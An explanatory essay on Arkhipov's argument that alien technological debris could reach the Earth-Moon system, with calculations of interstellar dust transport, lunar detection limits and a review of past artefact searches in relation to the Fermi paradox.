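# Arkhipov's "Earth-Moon system as a collector of alien artefacts" and the Fermi paradox

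## What did Arkhipov argue, and against which inference?

The Fermi paradox is the tension between the reasons to expect many technological civilisations in the Galaxy and the lack of any sign of them. A common response is to infer that civilisations are rare or absent, because if they were common, some would have come here, and there is no trace of them. In 1998 the Ukrainian radio astronomer Alexey Arkhipov published a four-page paper relevant to the claim that there is no trace, "Earth-Moon system as a collector of alien artefacts", in the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*. Arkhipov's idea was that debris from other civilisations could drift between the stars and land on the Earth and Moon without anyone having sent it. If that is right, somebody has to look for traces before concluding that there are none, and hardly anybody has looked.

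### The inference

The paradox takes its name from the physicist Enrico Fermi, who asked "Where is everybody?" during a conversation at Los Alamos in 1950. In *Some Thoughts on the Future of Technosignature Searches* (2026), the planetary scientist Ian Crawford notes that this question is not yet a paradox, and credits David Viewing with first spelling the paradox out in 1975. Roughly, the reasoning is that planets are common, the same physics and chemistry hold everywhere, and life appeared early on Earth, so life ought to be common too. Technology might be rare, since it took most of Earth's history to appear. But the average rocky planet in the Galaxy is about 7 billion years old, so if others developed at our pace, they would have an average head start of some 2.5 billion years. "And yet we do not see them", Viewing wrote. He thought that either intelligent life is much rarer than people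 believe or somebody is deliberately keeping our part of space in a natural state.

Michael Hart published his own version in the same year. He started from what he called Fact A, that there are no intelligent beings from outer space on Earth now, and concluded that the Galaxy has no other advanced civilisations. Frank Tipler later strengthened the argument by adding self-replicating probes, spacecraft that build copies of themselves from local material and send them on.

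Hart's premise, that aliens do not run the Earth, is much narrower than the claim that there is no trace of them, and we can know it without surveying the Moon. Crawford argues similarly that if anyone had taken over the planet for their own purposes in the past, we would not be here with our evolutionary history intact. The "no trace" claim also rules out objects as small as a bolt under the lunar dust or a speck of alloy in the seabed, and everyday observation cannot establish that none exist. Arkhipov's argument threatens the inference only where the inference relies on this wider premise.

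Crawford also uses a deliberately optimistic calculation to show why solid remains matter so much. If one technological civilisation arose in the Galaxy each year and lasted 1,000 years, about 1,000 would exist at any moment. The nearest would probably be several thousand light-years away, so it would be no surprise that radio telescopes have not detected any. Over the history of the Galaxy, however, there would have been about ten billion such civilisations, or one for every ten stars. Nearly all of them would be gone by now, so listening for signals would miss them, but a search for things they left behind might not.

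### Arkhipov and the search for artefacts

SETI, the search for extraterrestrial intelligence, has mostly been a search for radio or optical signals. SETA is the search for extraterrestrial artefacts, which are physical objects in the Solar System made by alien technology, whether sent on purpose or shed as waste. The term goes back to a 1983 paper by Robert Freitas.

Arkhipov came to SETA from radio astronomy. According to Gindilis and Gurvits (2019), *SETI in Russia, USSR and the post-Soviet space*, he worked at the Radio Astronomy Institute in Kharkiv, and in 1986 he looked for leaked signals resembling Earth's television broadcasts and picked out four candidate sources. His work on artefacts, mostly from the 1990s, dealt with alien rubbish and with traces of alien reconnaissance missions, for which he thought the Moon was the best place to look.

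Neither the text nor an abstract of the 1998 paper seems to be freely available online, so the argument below is a reconstruction from papers Arkhipov published in 1996, 1997 and 1999. Each number comes from the paper named with it. The 1998 paper's main subject is also uncertain. Crawford cites it for the drifting debris, while Arkhipov later cited it for the view that the Moon could serve as an indicator of past visits. The title fits either subject, and the paper may well have covered both.

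### How the debris would get here

The argument starts with the debris that spacefaring produces. Humanity has already produced a lot of it in about 70 years in space, with very few operations beyond Earth orbit. A civilisation that mined asteroids would presumably produce orders of magnitude more.

Some of the debris then has to leave its planetary system. In *Astroinfect Effect*, Arkhipov (1999) says it would be driven out by light pressure, gravitational encounters with planets, collisions, and explosions of the kind that sometimes destroy old satellites. He called this leakage inevitable, even for a civilisation that never attempts interstellar flight. Which mechanism matters depends on the object's size. Starlight can push a micron-sized speck out of its system, but a dead spacecraft needs a gravity assist from a giant planet. Gindilis and Gurvits report his estimate that between 3%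 and 15% of space debris ends up in interstellar space.

That percentage calls for some caution because most of our own debris orbits the Earth, and much of it will eventually fall back and burn up. The 1999 mechanism concerns artefacts in the outer parts of a planetary system, where the gravity of a large planet can be enough to eject them. How much escapes therefore depends on how active a civilisation is far from its home planet, and humanity has barely begun such activity.

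The Sun also moves, and over billions of years it passes many stars, each of which might have a thin cloud of debris around it. Arkhipov (1997), in *Extraterrestrial Technogenic Component of the Meteoroid Flux*, calculated that artefacts from 1.2 million nearby stars could have reached the Earth over its history, even if alien civilisations pollute space only at the current terrestrial rate. The physicist James Benford, quoted by Pinault (2024) in *Searching for Extraterrestrial Artefacts on the Moon and in the Solar System*, estimates that about two stars per million years pass within a light-year of us, which makes 9,000 in 4.5 billion years. Since the number of passing stars grows with the square of the distance, 1.2 million corresponds to all the stars that have come within roughly a dozen light-years. This figure includes every star whose debris could have arrived, whether or not the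 star ever had a civilisation.

Finally, the debris has to land and be preserved. Arkhipov thought some pieces would survive the fall through the Earth's atmosphere. The Earth is the bigger target, but weather, life and plate tectonics destroy or bury what falls on it. The Moon has no air and almost no geological activity, and its surface has been exposed for about 4 billion years.

None of these steps requires anybody to visit, to signal, or even to know that the Solar System exists.

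Times Higher Education, reporting on Arkhipov's 1996 paper in *The Observatory*, gave two incompatible figures for how often alien artefacts reach Earth, one every 117 years and 4,000 over the planet's history. One every 117 years adds up to about 38 million in 4.5 billion years, while 4,000 in that time means one every 1.1 million years. Both figures are unreliable because they depend on guesses about how many stars have planets and how much material their inhabitants turn into spacecraft. The same article pointed out that several meteorites reach the ground each year and that none has ever looked engineered. But if only one artefact arrived per century, and most fell in the ocean, we would probably not have found one anyway.

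Arkhipov also suggested that the debris could spread life from star to star (panspermia) if some of it carried microbes, and much of the 1997 paper's interest lies in this idea. He had assumed that fragments in interstellar space receive a radiation dose of 4 × 10⁻⁷ rad per second. Curt Mileikowsky pointed out that X-rays raise the dose to about 3 × 10⁻⁵ rad per second, some 75 times more, which would sterilise the smallest fragments before they had travelled a third of a light-year. Arkhipov accepted the correction in 1999 and concluded that only larger objects could shelter living spores. The correction doesn't affect the argument about artefacts, which doesn't depend on the debris carrying life.

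### Monuments or rubbish

G. V. Foster made a detailed case for searching nearby for alien objects before Arkhipov did, in a 1972 *Spaceflight* article called "Non-human artifacts in the Solar System". Foster had in mind objects placed deliberately, such as monitoring stations, robots, monuments and beacons, and concluded that they were more likely to last on airless bodies. A table in Freitas's book *Xenology*, adapted from Foster's figures, leaves out the Earth, Venus, Mars and the giant planets, and gives the Moon 7.8% of the remaining surface on which an artefact could survive for very long periods.

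Foster granted that explorers might leave tools and rubbish behind, but he expected an advanced civilisation to avoid abandoning large quantities of hardware. Pinault, Lacki and colleagues (2026), in *Micron-Scale Technosignatures*, describe Arkhipov as reversing this logic. On his view, by-products are more promising to look for, because every spacefaring civilisation makes them and natural processes spread them whether or not their makers intend it.

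There is no evidence either way about how tidy aliens are, but Arkhipov's position is less vulnerable than Foster's, which requires somebody to choose this particular planetary system and build something in it. Arkhipov's fails only if *every* civilisation, including those that died out suddenly, cleans up after itself nearly perfectly, even after collisions and explosions. However, his argument does require an enormous quantity of waste.

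Searching for waste also avoids a difficulty that Freitas (1983) raised in *The Search for Extraterrestrial Artifacts (SETA)*. No search can find a perfectly hidden probe, so a search can test only for visitors who do not much care whether we find them. Leaving debris is the extreme case of not caring. Crawford takes this further than Arkhipov did. In Viewing's second way out, now called the zoo hypothesis, other civilisations deliberately hide from us. Crawford reasons that they could perhaps keep their ships and signals away from the Solar System, but may be unable to stop dust from drifting in. A search for debris might then provide evidence even about civilisations that are hiding.

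Arkhipov's mechanism weakens Hart's premise that there is no trace of other civilisations, since nobody has looked for this kind of trace. But it also strengthens the premise that common civilisations would have left one. The usual replies to Hart are that interstellar travel is too hard, that nobody wanted to come, or that visitors came and cleaned up after themselves. These replies do not explain an absence of debris, which could arrive without travellers. If a proper search found nothing, the inference that civilisations are rare would therefore be stronger than it was before Arkhipov's argument.

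### No finds, hence no searches

In *Archaeological Reconnaissance of the Moon*, a later paper on lunar images, Arkhipov discussed why nobody looks for alien artefacts there. He wrote that scientists generally accept that there is no need to search because there are no artefacts on the Moon. He called this circular: "no finds, hence no searches, hence no finds". He added that presuming features are natural can keep people from recognising artificial structures in plain view. The ancient fortress of Koy-Krylgan-kala in Uzbekistan looked like an impact crater from the air until archaeologists dug there in 1956, and on the Moon it would look like one of countless craters.

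The complaint is fair against someone who concludes from "no trace" that civilisations are rare, and then from their rarity that a search would be pointless, because that reasoning is circular. Pinault makes a similar point when he warns that talk of a paradox can lead people to assume that what they do not see is not there. The complaint is less fair against someone who starts from Hart's Fact A. That person's reason for expecting to find nothing on the Moon may be poor, but it is not circular, because it does not depend on anyone having searched there.

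There were other obstacles besides low expectations. When Arkhipov asked the SETI community about it, Seth Shostak of the SETI Institute blamed a lack of funding and the small number of researchers, most of whom preferred to search for signals. A reviewer for the *Journal of the British Interplanetary Society*, which had published the 1998 paper, objected that Arkhipov had not tried to explain the features in his images as anything other than alien artefacts. This is a serious objection to his survey of the Moon, but not to the debris argument, in which he doesn't claim to have found anything.

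Crawford replies more generally to the worry about hidden evidence. He agrees that scientists might mistake something artificial for something natural, but doubts that this can explain the whole paradox, because people would recognise many alien activities immediately and some aliens might want us to notice them. This argument is strong for cities and beacons but weak for a speck of metal in a layer of dust, which nobody would recognise without a microscope.

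### How much debris would it take?

Everything so far shows that debris *could* arrive. Whether it is likely to depends on how much of it there is, and a rough calculation helps. The calculation is not Arkhipov's, and it aims only at the order of magnitude. The expected number of hits on the Moon is

$$N = n\,\sigma\,v\,t$$

where $n$ is the number of objects per unit volume of space, $\sigma$ is the cross-section of the Moon, $v$ is the speed at which the objects approach and $t$ is the time. The last three multiplied together give the volume of space that the Moon has swept through.

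The Moon has a radius of 1,737 km, so its cross-section is about 9.5 million square kilometres. Objects too heavy for interstellar gas to slow down should keep roughly the speed of the star they came from, so this estimate uses 30 km/s, the lower end of the range that Pinault and colleagues give for the spread of stellar speeds near the Sun. At that speed, the Moon sweeps out about 4 × 10²⁵ cubic kilometres over 4.5 billion years, which is only 12 cubic astronomical units (an astronomical unit is the distance from the Earth to the Sun).

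One expected hit therefore requires one object in every 12 cubic astronomical units of interstellar space. Near the Sun there are about 0.1 stars per cubic parsec, or one star per roughly 9 × 10¹⁶ cubic astronomical units. Dividing by 12 gives about **7 × 10¹⁵ objects per star**. Even then, the chance of at least one hit is only 63%, because one is the average number of hits, not the minimum.

A few corrections change this figure but not the conclusion. The Earth's cross-section is about 13 times the Moon's, so one hit on the Earth needs about 5 × 10¹⁴ objects per star. The Sun's gravity draws passing objects inwards and speeds them up, which roughly triples the rate of hits on both bodies. A much larger correction works in the other direction, because the figure is an average over all stars. If one star in a thousand ever had a spacefaring civilisation, each civilisation must shed a thousand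 times as many objects.

Only five of our spacecraft are leaving the Solar System, so delivering whole spacecraft at this rate looks hopeless. Counting fragments in Earth orbit does not help much. Pinault mentions a company that observes hundreds of thousands of pieces down to a centimetre or two across, but even if every one of them escaped, humanity would still fall short of the number needed by a factor of about ten billion. Arkhipov's "current terrestrial rate" can therefore deliver artefacts only if it continues for an immense time or if most of the objects are tiny.

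Small objects change the sum because a given mass makes so many more of them. Here is the mass that each star would have to release for one expected hit on the Moon:

| Object | Mass of one | Mass needed per star |
|---|---|---|
| Spacecraft | 1 tonne | 7 × 10¹⁵ tonnes, a ten-thousandth of the Moon |
| Fragment | 1 gram | 7 billion tonnes |
| Grain one micron across, as dense as rock | 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ kg | about 11 kg |

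The comparison in the last row is imperfect, because interstellar gas drags grains of that size along with it, so they do not travel like spacecraft. A search of the Moon would also need vast numbers of grains, not just one. But the top and bottom rows differ by nearly eighteen orders of magnitude, and no plausible correction closes that gap. If alien technology has reached the Moon by accident, it is far more likely to have arrived as dust than as a derelict ship.

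Arkhipov wrote about fragments of many sizes. He suggested as early as 1993 and 1994 that micron-scale particles could travel as interstellar dust, but Pinault and colleagues say that his main interest was in macroscopic objects. Lewis Pinault focused on the dust and named it after Arkhipov. An Arkhipov particle is a fragment of alien technology, a micron or less in size, that natural forces have carried between the stars.

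## Can alien debris reach the Moon, survive and be recognised?

Arkhipov's argument therefore depends on whether a speck of dust could reach the Moon and still be recognisable. Pinault and colleagues made the first detailed calculation, in a paper accepted by the *International Journal of Astrobiology* in November 2026. They trace grains from the stars that shed them to the lunar soil, and work out how much dust other civilisations could have released if a search of that soil found nothing. They have no evidence that such grains exist, and nobody has reported finding one.

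Their standard grain is a sphere about as dense as rock, with a radius of 0.3 microns and a mass of 3.4 × 10⁻¹⁶ kg. Larger grains tend to stay in their original planetary system, because starlight can drive a rocky grain away from a star like the Sun only if its radius is below about 0.4 microns. Much smaller grains erode faster, and magnetic fields deflect them more easily.

### Between the stars

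A grain that has left its star soon stops moving like one. It runs into interstellar gas, and after it has swept up roughly its own mass it drifts along with the gas. The time this takes is

$$t_{\text{drag}} = \frac{4}{3}\,\frac{r\rho}{\rho_{\text{gas}}\sqrt{v^2 + \frac{128}{9\pi}c^2}}$$

where $r$ and $\rho$ are the grain's radius and density, $\rho_{\text{gas}}$ is the density of the gas, $v$ is the grain's speed through it and $c$ is the speed of sound in it. For the standard grain moving at 10 km/s through gas with half a hydrogen atom per cubic centimetre, the answer is about 4.5 million years if we ignore the sound term, which would only shorten it. The grain covers about 150 light-years in that time.

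A grain of debris would survive the shortest time in gas hotter than a million degrees, where fast ions would knock atoms off its surface and wear it away in about 30 million years. Such gas fills roughly half of interstellar space but contains little of the total mass of interstellar gas, so a grain that moves with most of the gas should spend little time there. In cooler gas, the main danger is supernova shocks, which smash grains into each other. Pinault and colleagues estimate that a durable grain lasts between 100 million and a billion years. Their estimate is based on studies of natural dust, and an artificial material might last longer or break down sooner.

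A grain moving at 10 km/s for a hundred million years would travel about a kiloparsec (3,300 light-years). This is an upper bound on its distance from where it started, because turbulence makes its path crooked. A kiloparsec is a small part of the Galaxy, but the Sun has orbited the Galaxy 16 to 18 times in the past 4 billion years, taking the Moon through many different regions.

Even so, the Moon could have missed the dust altogether. If each release fills a bubble 100 parsecs in radius that lasts 100 million years, and one Sun-like star in 10,000 has a release in 10 billion years, the Solar System has crossed only about three bubbles. If releases are much rarer, it may have crossed none.

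### A slow landing

Most grains that reach the Moon are destroyed on impact. An object that falls towards the Sun from rest is moving at 42 km/s when it reaches the Earth's distance from the Sun, and in laboratory tests micron-sized grains mostly melt or vaporise in impacts faster than about 5 km/s. To survive, a grain has to arrive with nearly the same velocity as the Earth and Moon, which orbit the Sun at 30 km/s.

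Sunlight makes this possible because it pushes the grain outwards while gravity pulls it in. If $\beta$ is the ratio of the push to the pull, the grain's speed at the Earth's distance from the Sun is given by

$$v^2 = v_\infty^2 + 2(1-\beta)\,v_\oplus^2$$

where $v_\infty$ is its speed far from the Sun and $v_\oplus$ is the Earth's orbital speed. Take a grain that approaches at 20 km/s with $\beta$ = 0.72, close to the value for the standard grain. The right-hand side is 400 + 500 = 900, so the grain reaches the Earth's orbit at exactly 30 km/s. It must also be travelling in the same plane and direction as the Earth, just graze the Earth's orbit at its closest point to the Sun, and get there when the Earth and Moon do.

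Pinault and colleagues allow grains to miss each of these conditions slightly, up to a relative speed of 5 km/s. If the grains drift with the local gas and the Sun moves through it at 20 km/s, about **0.3%** of the interstellar flux of suitably sized grains arrives slowly enough. If the grains have instead kept the faster and more varied motions of the stars they came from, the fraction is about **0.02%**.

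Both figures depend heavily on the 5 km/s threshold, because the fraction varies with its fourth power. If a material could survive only 2.5 km/s, only a sixteenth as many grains would qualify. The threshold refers to the grain's speed before the Moon's gravity accelerates it. Anything falling onto the Moon from deep space hits at 2.4 km/s or more, and a grain that approaches at 5 km/s hits at about 5.5 km/s.

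The calculation treats sunlight much better than the solar wind. Pinault and colleagues leave out the force of the wind's magnetic field, which deflects electrically charged grains, and warn that their results are unreliable for the smallest charged grains. Including this force would probably lower the fraction, except when a dense interstellar cloud or a nearby supernova pushed the solar wind back towards the Sun and left the Moon exposed.

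Even a slow landing may destroy a grain. When engineers fired projectiles at carbon-fibre spacecraft panels at several kilometres per second, recognisable fibres could survive, but the panels' layered structure broke apart. A searcher might therefore find scraps, melted residue or an odd microscopic crater rather than a whole grain. Nobody has measured how often artificial grains of this size would leave anything recognisable in lunar soil, and Pinault and colleagues want laboratories to test this by firing advanced materials into imitation regolith.

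Small impacts keep churning the regolith and bury the debris that survives. The mixing depth grows a little more slowly than the square root of time, reaching about 20 cm after 100 million years and 1.1 m after 4 billion. A column one metre deep therefore holds most of the grains that ever fell on the square metre above it. Pinault and colleagues treat such a column as equivalent to 3.5 billion years of exposure.

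### What an empty cubic metre would rule out

Their main result is that if a complete search of a cubic metre of regolith found no artificial grains, it would rule out Sun-like stars typically dispersing more than about 0.1 Earth masses of durable artificial dust over the history of the Galaxy. "Sun-like" here means stars of 1 to 1.25 solar masses, which are bright enough to expel the grains and shine steadily for at least 4.5 billion years, about as long as technology took to appear on Earth. They make up about 1% of all stars.

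We can derive the limit by working backwards from the empty cubic metre:

1. If the expected number of grains in the sample is $N$, the chance of finding none is $e^{-N}$, which is 5% when $N$ = 3. An empty sample therefore excludes, with 95% confidence, any supply of dust that would have left three or more recognisable grains in it.
2. Three grains per square metre in 3.5 billion years is a flux of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁷ grains per square metre per second.
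3. The flux is a quarter of the number density times the speed. The speed to use is 0.01 km/s, a low estimate of the real approach speed multiplied by the fraction of grains that arrive slowly. This gives one grain of the right size in every 100 million cubic kilometres of space.
4. If grains of this size make up 2% of the dust by mass, there are about 5 × 10¹⁸ kg of artificial dust per cubic parsec.
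5. There is one suitable star per 1,000 cubic parsecs, so each must keep 5 × 10²¹ kg in circulation. Since a grain lasts 100 million years, the star has to supply that amount 100 times in 10 billion years. The total is 5 × 10²³ kg, or about **0.1 Earth masses**.

In one line, the mass per star is

$$M = \frac{4Nm}{f\,n\,u\,A\,t}\cdot\frac{T}{\tau}$$

where $m$ is the mass of a grain, $f$ is the 2%, $n$ is the density of suitable stars, $u$ is the effective speed, $A$ and $t$ are the area and exposure time of the sample, $\tau$ is the lifetime of a grain and $T$ is 10 billion years.

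The limit applies to the average mass released per suitable star, so it would exclude 0.1 Earth masses from every such star, and also 10 Earth masses from one in a hundred. But if the dust stays in bubbles, the limit does not hold for releases rarer than about one per 10,000 stars, however large they are.

Some of the inputs are cautious. If grains last a billion years instead of 100 million, the limit falls to 0.01 Earth masses. But the calculation also makes the very generous assumption that every grain that lands slowly stays recognisable and that the searchers recognise it. If they would recognise only 1% of these grains, the limit rises to 10 Earth masses. This is a large weakness, because they would have to find the three grains, which together weigh about a trillionth of a gram, in about 1.5 tonnes of soil.

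### How weak the limit is

Our five spacecraft leaving the Solar System have a combined mass of a few tonnes, or about 100 kg a year averaged over several decades. A civilisation that kept up this rate for a billion years would release 10¹¹ kg, about one five-trillionth of the limit. To reach the limit in 10 billion years, it would have to launch about twenty heavy rockets every second, each carrying 100 tonnes, and turn all the cargo into escaping dust.

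Searching a larger area lowers the limit proportionally. But even examining every grain in the top metre of the whole Moon would only lower it to about 10¹⁰ kg per star, and a civilisation would take 100 million years to shed that much at our rate. If every Sun-like star had hosted a civilisation like ours for a million years, we should still expect to find nothing.

This is far more pessimistic than the rough count in the previous section, where about 11 kg of dust per star was enough for one hit somewhere on the Moon. The two figures differ by a factor of about a billion, nearly all of it because most artificial dust would come from the wrong stars, have the wrong size, wear away or hit too fast:

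| Reason | Effect on the mass needed per star |
|---|---|
| Only 1% of stars are suitable | × 100 |
| Only 2% of the dust has the right size | × 50 |
| Grains wear away and need replacing | × 100 |
| Few grains arrive slowly (0.01 km/s effective speed, not 30) | × 3,000 |
| Three expected finds instead of one hit, and a shorter exposure | × 4 |
| The standard grain is lighter | ÷ 5 |

### Where so much dust could come from

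Lost spacecraft would not add up to a tenth of an Earth mass. Such masses are less far-fetched if some civilisations build on the scale of planets. The usual example is a Dyson swarm, a vast number of satellites that surround a star and collect much of its light.

*Ground to Dust* (Lacki 2025) calculates what happens to such a swarm after its owners stop steering it. If the orbits are random, a satellite can expect a collision after roughly one orbital period divided by the fraction of the sky that the swarm covers. For a complete swarm at the Earth's distance from a Sun-like star, this is about two months. Destruction would take only days, because each collision produces fragments that hit other satellites. The satellites meet at around 30 km/s, roughly a hundred times the speed needed to break hardware like ours. A sparse swarm of 340 plates, each as wide as the Earth, would last much longer,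 but only tens of thousands of years once collisions began.

Careful builders would arrange the orbits so that they never cross, but the gravity of other planets would slowly undo the arrangement. With a planet like Jupiter in the system, steeply tilted orbits at the Earth's distance stretch and flatten over about 150,000 years and begin to cross.

The fragments grind each other down until they are small enough for starlight to blow them away, which takes about one more orbit. Around a dim red dwarf, the light is too weak to do this, and the swarm ends up as gas. *Dust to Dust* (Lacki, 2026) connects this to Arkhipov's idea, since builders who never leave their own star could still scatter the remains of what they built across interstellar space.

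The amount of dust depends on the mass of the swarms. Lacki gives a mass of 47 Earths for a complete swarm whose panels have the same mass per unit area as a layer of water one metre deep. If one Sun-like star in 500 had ever had such a swarm and all of it had turned to dust, the total would reach the limit. The lightest swarm that sunlight would not push away has a mass of about 2 × 10²⁰ kg. If every Sun-like star had had one of these and they had all turned to dust, the total would still be 2,500 times below the limit. There is no evidence that anyone has built either kind.

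Astronomers can also look for intact swarms, which would glow in the infrared. The Hephaistos project checked about five million stars and found seven candidates, at least one of which turned out to be a background galaxy. Pinault and colleagues calculate that if swarms stay visible for a million years, this result means that fewer than about one star in 140 has a swarm at some point in 10 billion years. If swarms fall apart within a thousand years, nearly every star could have had one without Hephaistos detecting any. The dust search is most useful if swarms are this short-lived, because dust on the Moon could reveal a swarm however briefly it lasted.

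### Telling a grain from dust and from spacecraft

The first step would be to sort through images. Pinault's group has trained a neural network, YOLO-ET, to pick out unusual grains and tiny craters in microscope pictures. In a demonstration, it located ground-up satellite electronics in imitation lunar soil. Those pieces had passed through an 80-micron sieve, so some could be a hundred times wider than the standard grain, and we can infer little from the demonstration about how well the method would work at 0.3 microns.

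The network only picks out candidates. Laboratories would then measure each one's chemical elements and isotopes (atoms of the same element with different masses) and examine its internal structure. No single measurement would be enough. An unusual mix of isotopes can show that a grain formed around another star, but meteorites already contain natural grains like that. An engineered alloy can show that a grain was manufactured, but it could have come from people, who have left metal, paint, plastic and rocket exhaust on the Moon and could contaminate samples during collection or in the laboratory. A manufactured material with isotopes unlike the Solar System's would be much harder to explain as natural or as human contamination. Pinault and colleagues also want missions to publish lists of the materials they carry, so that laboratories can compare candidates with them, and they want independent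 laboratories to repeat any finding.

Even a perfect search could also miss real debris, because a layered ceramic could shatter into what looks like ordinary mineral. Searchers could look for surviving fragments in agglutinates, glassy lumps that form when small impacts melt the soil. The heat destroys most silicates, but tungsten alloys and some ceramics could survive sealed in the glass, and magnets can separate the lumps from the rest of the soil.

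Nobody can yet examine a cubic metre in this way. All the Apollo missions brought back 382 kg, which is between a quarter and a third of a cubic metre. Laboratories prepare lunar soil for electron microscopes a few milligrams at a time, so a cubic metre would need hundreds of millions of samples.

### Particles sent on purpose

The limit assumes that dust leaks from an average population of stars and drifts here with the gas, so it does not cover dust that somebody aimed at us. Pinault and colleagues call deliberately dispersed grains Bracewell particles, after Ronald Bracewell, who proposed in 1960 that other civilisations might send messenger probes. Such grains could carry inscribed information or simple sensors, and their number on the Moon would depend on what the senders wanted.

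Deliberate delivery also needs very little material. About 1.4 kg of micron-sized grains, spread gently and evenly over the whole Moon, would put around three grains in each cubic metre of soil. A few milligrams would give the same concentration within a patch of 100 square kilometres, but a searcher who did not know the patch's location would have to sample about 380,000 random places to have a good chance of hitting it.

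## How much of the Earth-Moon system has been searched, and what does finding nothing show?

Nobody can yet search the lunar soil for dust on the scale needed, but astronomers have made a few searches for larger objects on the Moon and in orbits near the Earth. None has found an alien artefact. How much we can conclude from this depends on search completeness, the probability that the searches so far would have found an artefact if one were there.

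### What a null result is worth

A null result is a search that finds nothing. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu (2011), in *On the likelihood of non-terrestrial artifacts in the Solar System*, worked out how much one should change our minds. If a region holds no artefacts, a search of it is certain to find none. If it does hold one, a search with completeness $C$ still misses it with probability $1-C$. By Bayes' theorem, a null result therefore multiplies the odds that an artefact is present by $1-C$:

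$$\frac{p(\text{present}\mid\text{null})}{p(\text{absent}\mid\text{null})} = (1-C)\,\frac{p(\text{present})}{p(\text{absent})}$$

They write the same result as $p(\text{absent}\mid\text{null}) = \Theta/(\Theta+1-C)$, where $\Theta$ is the odds against an artefact before the search.

$C$ depends on the size of the object. If the images show details as small as the object, $C$ is the share of the region that the search covered; otherwise, it is zero. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu considered probes between 1 and 10 metres across.

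The following figures are illustrative, since nobody knows the right starting probability:

| Completeness | Starting from 10% | Starting from 50% | Starting from 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.9% | 49.7% | 89.9% |
| 50% | 5.3% | 33.3% | 81.8% |
| 90% | 1.1% | 9.1% | 47.4% |
| 99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 8.3% |

Finding nothing is weak evidence of absence when little has been searched. Someone who starts with even odds that artefacts are present should barely lower that estimate after searching 1% of the system without finding any, but should lower it to 9.1% after searching 90%.

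The table assumes at most one artefact. If there were 500, scattered independently and at random, the probability that a 1% search would miss them all is only 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. A small search that finds nothing is therefore weak evidence against a lone probe but can be strong evidence against a large population, which is why a single cubic metre of regolith could set a limit on dust.

Starting with even odds also favours the existence of artefacts more than it seems to. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu chose even odds because they did not know the real probability, and applied them to one region at a time. But if ten regions each had an independent 50% chance of holding an artefact, the chance that all ten were empty would be about 0.1%. Anyone who thinks an empty Solar System is at all likely has to start with a much lower probability for each region.

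### How much people have searched

Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu estimated the share of several regions that people had examined well enough to find such a probe. The last column applies their formula with even odds:

| Region | Share searched | Probability that it holds no artefact |
|---|---|---|
| Earth | 70% to 100% | 77% to 100% |
| Moon | at most 50% | at most 67% |
| Mars | at most 10% | at most 53% |
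| Lagrange points, asteroid belt, Kuiper belt | at most 0.1% | about 50% |

The figure for the Earth is based on the spread of people over most of the surface and on tracking systems that should detect metre-sized objects approaching the planet. It excludes the deep ocean and anything underground.

The figure for the Moon comes from the Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter (LRO), a NASA spacecraft that has been photographing the surface since 2009, at a resolution of half a metre per pixel at best. This figure is too high because it counts all photographed ground as searched, but somebody also has to examine the photographs and recognise what is in them. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu themselves point out that a 10-metre satellite and a 10-metre boulder would look alike in an LRO image, and they suggest also checking for odd temperatures or minerals.

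The photographs have improved since then, but hardly anyone has searched them for artefacts. Vidal, Fields and colleagues (2026), in *The Search for Technosignatures*, a review of possible signs of alien technology, list the Moon as mapped at 0.5 metres, compared with 100 metres for Mars as a whole, 250 metres for Mercury and a kilometre for Venus. They write that a systematic search of the LRO images for artefacts "remains to be done". Photographic coverage of the Moon is therefore good for objects a few metres across, but search completeness is probably still close to zero.

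### Searches of nearby orbits

Freitas and Valdes (1980), in *A Search for Natural or Artificial Objects*, looked around two Earth-Moon Lagrange points, L4 and L5. These lie on the Moon's orbit, 60 degrees ahead of the Moon and 60 degrees behind, and a spacecraft might park there using little fuel. The Sun's gravity makes the points themselves unstable. In one simulation, an object left at L4 escaped from the Earth-Moon system after 579 days. But wide loops around the points are stable, and Freitas and Valdes thought these would be a natural place for visitors to leave a probe.

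In August and September 1979 they took 81 photographs of these areas with a 30-inch telescope in California, and nine more of a star cluster to measure how faint an object they could detect. They steered the telescope along the path a parked object would follow. Each photograph combined two ten-minute exposures with a slight shift between them, so a real object would appear as a pair of dots, unlike most flaws in the film. They divided every picture into 288 squares and checked each square by eye.

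They found nothing down to about 14th magnitude. In the places they photographed, this ruled out objects at least as large as Skylab, the American space station of the 1970s, and more reflective than the Moon. A probe a few metres across would have been too faint to detect. They called the search preliminary and estimated that a better telescope could reach 21st magnitude, about 600 times fainter, enough to detect an object the size of the Pioneer 10 spacecraft. A second search by the pair, published in 1983, also found nothing.

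An empty Lagrange point is evidence against past visits only if derelicts would stay there. Freitas and Valdes expected the stable orbits to hold objects over geological time. Haqq-Misra and Kopparapu argue that the pressure of sunlight would push out anything 1 to 10 metres across unless it had working engines. If they are right, even a perfect search there would mostly be a search for active probes.

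Sunlight glinting off human satellites now complicates any search closer to Earth. Villarroel, Watters and colleagues (2025), in *A Cost-Effective Search for Extraterrestrial Probes in the Solar System*, avoid this problem by looking inside the Earth's shadow. Direct sunlight cannot reach an object there, so anything bright is probably producing its own light, which few human satellites do.

As a demonstration, they took 11,029 brief flashes and other one-off detections recorded between 2019 and 2022 by the Zwicky Transient Facility, a sky survey in California. Of these, 262 fell in the part of the sky that Earth's shadow covers at the height of geostationary satellites. Most of the promising cases were known asteroids. The one remaining case of significant interest was an uncatalogued object, or perhaps several, seen three times in 100 minutes and moving across the sky about six times faster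 than a typical main-belt asteroid. It may be an asteroid closer to Earth. They looked for it in later images, but its predicted position fell in a gap between the camera's detectors.

This method can pick out a working probe among thousands of satellites, but Villarroel and colleagues warn that it may miss old or dead objects. It therefore hardly tests Arkhipov's idea, because drifting debris emits no light of its own.

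### Arkhipov's survey of the Moon

Arkhipov searched the Moon for ruins rather than debris, using pictures from the American orbiter Clementine. Its high-resolution camera showed details of 9 to 27 metres. The camera took about 600,000 images, and Arkhipov processed some 80,000 from near the poles, where low sunlight brings out the relief.

Arkhipov's main test relied on natural landscapes looking much the same at different scales. Small craters, for example, resemble large ones. Buildings have typical sizes, so they should disturb this pattern. He combined the test with a search for lines meeting at right angles, and the computer selected about 5% of the images. He then inspected these by eye and rejected about 97% of them, which left 128 for his catalogue. He dropped every feature that lined up with the surrounding geology, since natural fractures probably explained it, and 47 remained.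 He ranked 18 of these highest because they departed from natural scenery by more than three standard deviations.

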